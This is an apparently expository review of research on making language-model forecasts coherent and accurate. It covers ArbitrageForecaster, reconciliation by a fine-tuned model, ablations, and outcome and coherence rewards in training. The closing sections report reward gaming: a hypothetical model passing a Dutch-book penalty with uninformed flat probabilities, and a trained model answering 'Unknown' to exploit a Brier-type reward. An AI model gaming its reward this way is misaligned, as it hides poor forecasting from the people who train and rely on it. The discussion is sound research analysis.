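More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but general ability could produce both. Researchers can test whether coherence itself helps by correcting a model's contradictory forecasts, changing nothing else, and comparing Brier scores before and after on resolved questions.

The dominance theorem covers only the total squared error, so it doesn't establish whether making forecasts coherent improves the forecast for a single event, which is what someone asking about that event cares about.

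### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues turned their log-market score into a method of correction. The prices at which the imaginary trader stops are coherent, so they can replace the original forecasts. ArbitrageForecaster, the system built on this idea, answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes the related questions needed for a check, such as the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary forecaster, in these tests GPT-4o-mini, for the probability of each question separately.
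3. It calculates the trader's final prices and returns the one for the original question.

For example, if GPT-4o-mini gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 0.45.

One pass doesn't ensure coherence, even on the check used for the correction, because ArbitrageForecaster adjusts the answer to each question using that question's own related questions. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 to answer the original question, giving about 0.55. It combines 0.6 and 0.7 to answer the first rewording, giving about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.1 apart.

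Negation is easier, because negating a question twice gives nearly the original question. ArbitrageForecaster therefore uses nearly the same pair of forecasts to correct its answers for an event and its negation, and the two corrected probabilities sum to about 1.

The remedy for paraphrases is to apply the correction again to its own output. A second pass combines 0.55 and 0.65 into about 0.60. After r passes, the answer is a weighted average, in log-odds, of the forecasts for r + 1 successive wordings, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for two passes. The answers to neighbouring wordings converge if the forecasts stabilise as the rewording continues. If every rewording raised the log-odds by the same amount, the gap in log-odds between neighbouring answers would never shrink.

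One pass of correcting a question for all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model, and r passes take 49ʳ. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost with GPT-4o-mini at about $0.02 per question for one pass and $2,500 for four. They therefore tested only Negation, Paraphrase, those two in sequence, and ExpEvidence, the averaging rule for conditional forecasts.

Correcting for a check made the forecasts more coherent on that check, and extra passes helped further. The gain was largest for Negation and smallest for ExpEvidence. Correcting for Paraphrase after Negation did not undo the first correction. However, the corrections did not reliably improve results on other checks or the Brier score. The researchers had expected ExpEvidence to improve accuracy, because it adjusts each forecast for a second event that might bear on it, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

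This is less surprising because every correction only recombines GPT-4o-mini's own forecasts. Averaging two of them removes some noise but adds no information about the event. The experiments were also preliminary and used one small model from 2024, so they could have missed a modest gain.

### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues started from the observation that contradictory forecasts usually rest on different arguments. Those arguments may show which forecast deserves more trust. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win by at least 1% might rest on party nominations, while a forecast that the candidate will win by 5% rests on the economy and the polls. Someone who reads both arguments can weigh all the evidence together.

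Along with each forecast, GPT-5.1 with search had given a short explanation, reasons for and against the event, and the main uncertainties. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, to revise these forecasts. For each question, Qwen's prompt contained the wording, forecast and reasoning for every question in the group. The revised forecast was the probability Qwen gave to "yes" as its first token.

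Training minimised a loss with three parts of nearly equal weight:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × inconsistency + 0.34 × distance from the original forecasts

The inconsistency term adds the squared errors for complements and partitions to five times the average drop along nested chains. The distance term is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages large revisions. The Brier term covers only the original questions, because the researchers did not look up outcomes for the generated ones.

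The training questions all resolved before March 2026. The test questions came out on or after May 10, 2026, after the release of Qwen3.6, so the model could not have memorised their outcomes. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| | GPT-5.1 with search | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Mean squared negation error | 0.047 | 0.005 | −88.9% |
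| Mean squared partition error | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90.2% |
| Nested events, average drop per link | 0.019 | 0.003 | −82.5% |

The typical miss fell from 0.22 to 0.07 for negation pairs and from 0.47 to 0.15 for partitions. Accuracy improved by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. The Brier score for the complements fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, nearly equal to the score for the original questions.

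### Simpler corrections

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with five simpler ones. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition violations | Nested-event violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation by the fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
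| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards their group's average | −0.9% | −2.8% | −23.7% |
| Moving forecasts away from 0.5 | +1.7% | +27.8% | +5.3% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the group | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection replaces the forecasts with the nearest coherent set, which treats every forecast in a group as equally trustworthy. Suppose the forecasts are 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, projection moves the first forecast away from the correct value, but the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

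The 2.8% gain from projection is for the original questions alone. Making only the negation pairs coherent would have left the average score on those questions about the same, so the gain probably came from making the partitions and nested chains coherent.

The ten-run average is the most important comparison because it uses no related questions and requires similar resources. It needs ten forecasts for each original question, while reconciliation needs 7.2 on average, plus the fine-tuned model. Reconciliation produced clearly more coherent forecasts and had a better Brier score, but the difference in Brier score was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The evidence therefore doesn't establish that reconciling related questions produces more accurate forecasts than averaging ten answers to the same question.

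The comparison also omits an obvious combination of the two methods, projecting the ten-run averages. The resulting forecasts would be fully coherent. If projection improved the averages by another 2.8%, the total gain would be about 9.2%, but the real gain would probably be smaller because averaging already removes some of the contradictions. Combining the methods would also take about 72 forecasts per original question.

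Moving every forecast in a fixed direction didn't help much either way. The method that moves forecasts away from 0.5 multiplies their log-odds by √3, on the theory that language models are too cautious. This turns 0.7 into 0.81 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the sum of a negation pair of 0.7 and 0.5 rises from 1.2 to 1.31. That these adjustments failed suggests the fine-tuned model did more than move all of GPT-5.1's forecasts away from or toward 0.5.

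The clearest case of coherence failing to improve accuracy came when researchers asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the group of forecasts. The prompt listed the questions, the initial forecasts and the rules, and told the model to choose the coherent probabilities that best matched its judgment. GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule, but its Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.158. This doesn't conflict with the dominance theorem, because the model was free to choose a coherent set far from its original forecasts. The 4% increase could be due to chance, since the researchers didn't test whether it was significant. They tested the reconciled forecasts only against those of the fine-tuned model, which was clearly more accurate.

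### What produced the improvement

Yuan and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of their method at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Complement and partition violations | Nested-event violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No inconsistency term in the loss | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| No reasoning in the prompt | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
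| GPT-5.1 instead of the fine-tuned model | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |

Dropping the inconsistency term left accuracy essentially unchanged (p = 0.70), so the gain in accuracy did not come from it. The term did make the forecasts much more coherent, but even without it, violations on complements and partitions fell by about half, probably because greater accuracy limits how far forecasts can contradict each other.

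Dropping the reasoning removed about 70% of the accuracy gain but hardly affected coherence. The remaining gain of 2.7% is almost the same as the gain from projection, which also uses only the numbers. GPT-5.1's forecasts for related questions therefore seem to contain a little useful information about the original question, and its written arguments much more.

Those arguments didn't have to concern related questions. When the model read ten accounts of the same question instead, the Brier score improved by 8.9%, which is not detectably different from the full method's improvement. No version used the reasoning from a single run, so we can't tell whether the gain requires several accounts or only a trained second reader. Qwen3.6 may also have known about more recent events than GPT-5.1, though the small gain without reasoning suggests this mattered little.

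The two versions in which GPT-5.1 reconciled the forecasts support the same conclusion. When it was given the reasoning but no explicit rules, its forecasts became more accurate but stayed nearly as incoherent as before. Giving it the rules without the reasoning made its forecasts perfectly coherent but no more accurate. The prompts also differed in format, with GPT-5.1 revising one forecast at a time in the first version and the whole group in the second.

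The inconsistency term did not detectably reduce accuracy, which is useful to anyone who needs consistent numbers. The method has been shown to work only on small groups of questions with three kinds of relation, and someone has to supply the related questions.

### Training on outcomes alone

Training can also change the forecaster itself, so that its answers need no repair. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct outcomes but not for coherence. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, the reward was the negative of the squared error.

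The trained model's forecasts were more accurate and, on most checks, more coherent. For the checks that changed most in either direction, the table shows how much the average violation changed on the questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | Log-market score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|
| And | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| Or | −12% | +28% |
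| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten together | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives overall reductions of 44% and 19%, but the detailed scores support the smaller figures of 15% and 4%.

Training the model to forecast better thus removed some contradictions it didn't target, but worsened the simplest one, between a question and its negation. A tendency to give lower probabilities after training would explain this. In a related test, Qwen3-8B got only about a fifth of open-ended questions right, so the reward favoured low values of q. Suppose the model learned to multiply all its forecasts by 0.75. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 for two paraphrases would move closer together, to 0.45 and 0.375. But coherent forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 for a question and its negation would become 0.45 and 0.30, which sum to 0.75 instead of 1. Negation is the only one of the ten checks that requires a fixed total.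 The average sum for negation pairs before and after training would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Rewards for coherence

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that outcome rewards are too easy to earn in forecasting. A model rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning, but one that forecasts 0.99 for no good reason gets almost the full reward whenever the event happens. After enough training on the same outcomes, the model's forecasts may drift towards 0 and 1 regardless of the evidence.

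Lee and colleagues propose two additional rewards, one based on another language model's grading of the forecaster's reasoning and the other on the forecaster's answers to related questions. For an election, these questions might be whether a candidate will lead the October polls or whether two candidates will form an alliance. The researchers reason that a model with real understanding should make coherent predictions about several connected events, unlike a model that was merely lucky.

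These related questions differ from the ones in a coherence test because no law of probability links their forecasts. A candidate can lead in October and still lose, for example. The trainer therefore still needs to know what happened to give a reward. The paper proposes this scheme but doesn't test it. As evidence that consistency helps, Lee and colleagues cite the winner of a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters. If asked whether the economy would first shrink in autumn, the winning system also considered summer and winter. That is encouraging, but contest entries differ in many ways, so we can't tell from one winner how much this step contributed.

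Andrews proposes a penalty that needs no outcomes, the profit per unit stake from the best Dutch book against the model's answers.

The main attraction is that a trainer can generate any number of training questions without waiting for outcomes or paying people to grade answers. The penalty also catches every contradiction within a set, and it shrinks gradually as the forecasts become more coherent, so the model gets credit for partial progress. Andrews would include several descriptions of each event so that the penalty would increase when answers change with the wording.

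The bets that guarantee a profit show which forecasts to change. In the Dutch book against gpt-oss-120b, the bettor staked a third on each of two return bins and a third against the two combined. Raising a forecast by a small amount lowers the guaranteed profit by that amount times the stake on the event. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by raising the forecasts for the two bins and lowering the forecast for the combination. The bettor staked nothing on the other eleven forecasts for that stock-day, so training doesn't directly correct them, even if they contain smaller contradictions.

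Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the same profit as a reward for a whole set of answers, though they have not tried it. They note that gpt-oss-120b was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 events at once, so training might teach it to think through related events before answering a single question. A calculated reward might also be less noisy than one from another trained model. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which Betz and Richardson made small language models more coherent by training them on their own output. The martingale fine-tuning by Kim and colleagues also reduced the violations it targeted, but its effects on calibration were mixed.

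Paleka and colleagues also suggest training a model on the output of ArbitrageForecaster after several passes. This resembles AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from moves found by its own search. The extra passes would then run during training instead of each time the model makes a forecast. But AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game, which determine who wins, while ArbitrageForecaster uses only the model's other forecasts, so the analogy gives little reason to expect better accuracy.

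### Whether a model can learn to pass without forecasting better

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on coherence might "Goodhart" the measure, a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. ArbitrageForecaster had already improved its coherence on the chosen checks without becoming more accurate.

A complete Dutch-book penalty doesn't prevent this. In the share-return test, a model could learn to give each of the four bins a probability of 0.25 and add these up for every larger event. The penalty would be zero on all 14 events. If returns followed a normal distribution, this model would have an expected Brier score of about 0.214, close to the worst score among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, even though it would be more coherent than any of them.

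One reply is to use more checks. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world would struggle to pass many different ones, and they suggest drawing a few at random for each question to avoid running them all. They also suggest training a second model to write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail, and Andrews makes a similar proposal. Both ideas would make it harder for a forecaster to pass by learning a few tricks, especially on questions about elections and wars, which have no obvious list of equal cases, as questions with four fixed bins do. But neither would expose forecasts that are coherent and uninformed, because those forecasts contain no contradictions.

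The stronger reply is to keep rewarding accuracy as well. Andrews says that coherence is not enough and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. Outcome rewards have loopholes too. When *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* rewarded only a version of the Brier score on open-ended questions, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. A coherence penalty could close a different loophole. A model that had drifted towards certainty might give 0.99 to each of three rival candidates, and the penalty for that would be large.

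Yuan and colleagues' results support rewarding both accuracy and coherence, at least when training a model to revise another model's forecasts. Their method improved the Brier score by 9.7% when training rewarded accuracy but not coherence, and by 9.3% when it rewarded both. They did not train a version on coherence without the Brier term, which would directly test whether a label-free penalty can improve accuracy by itself.
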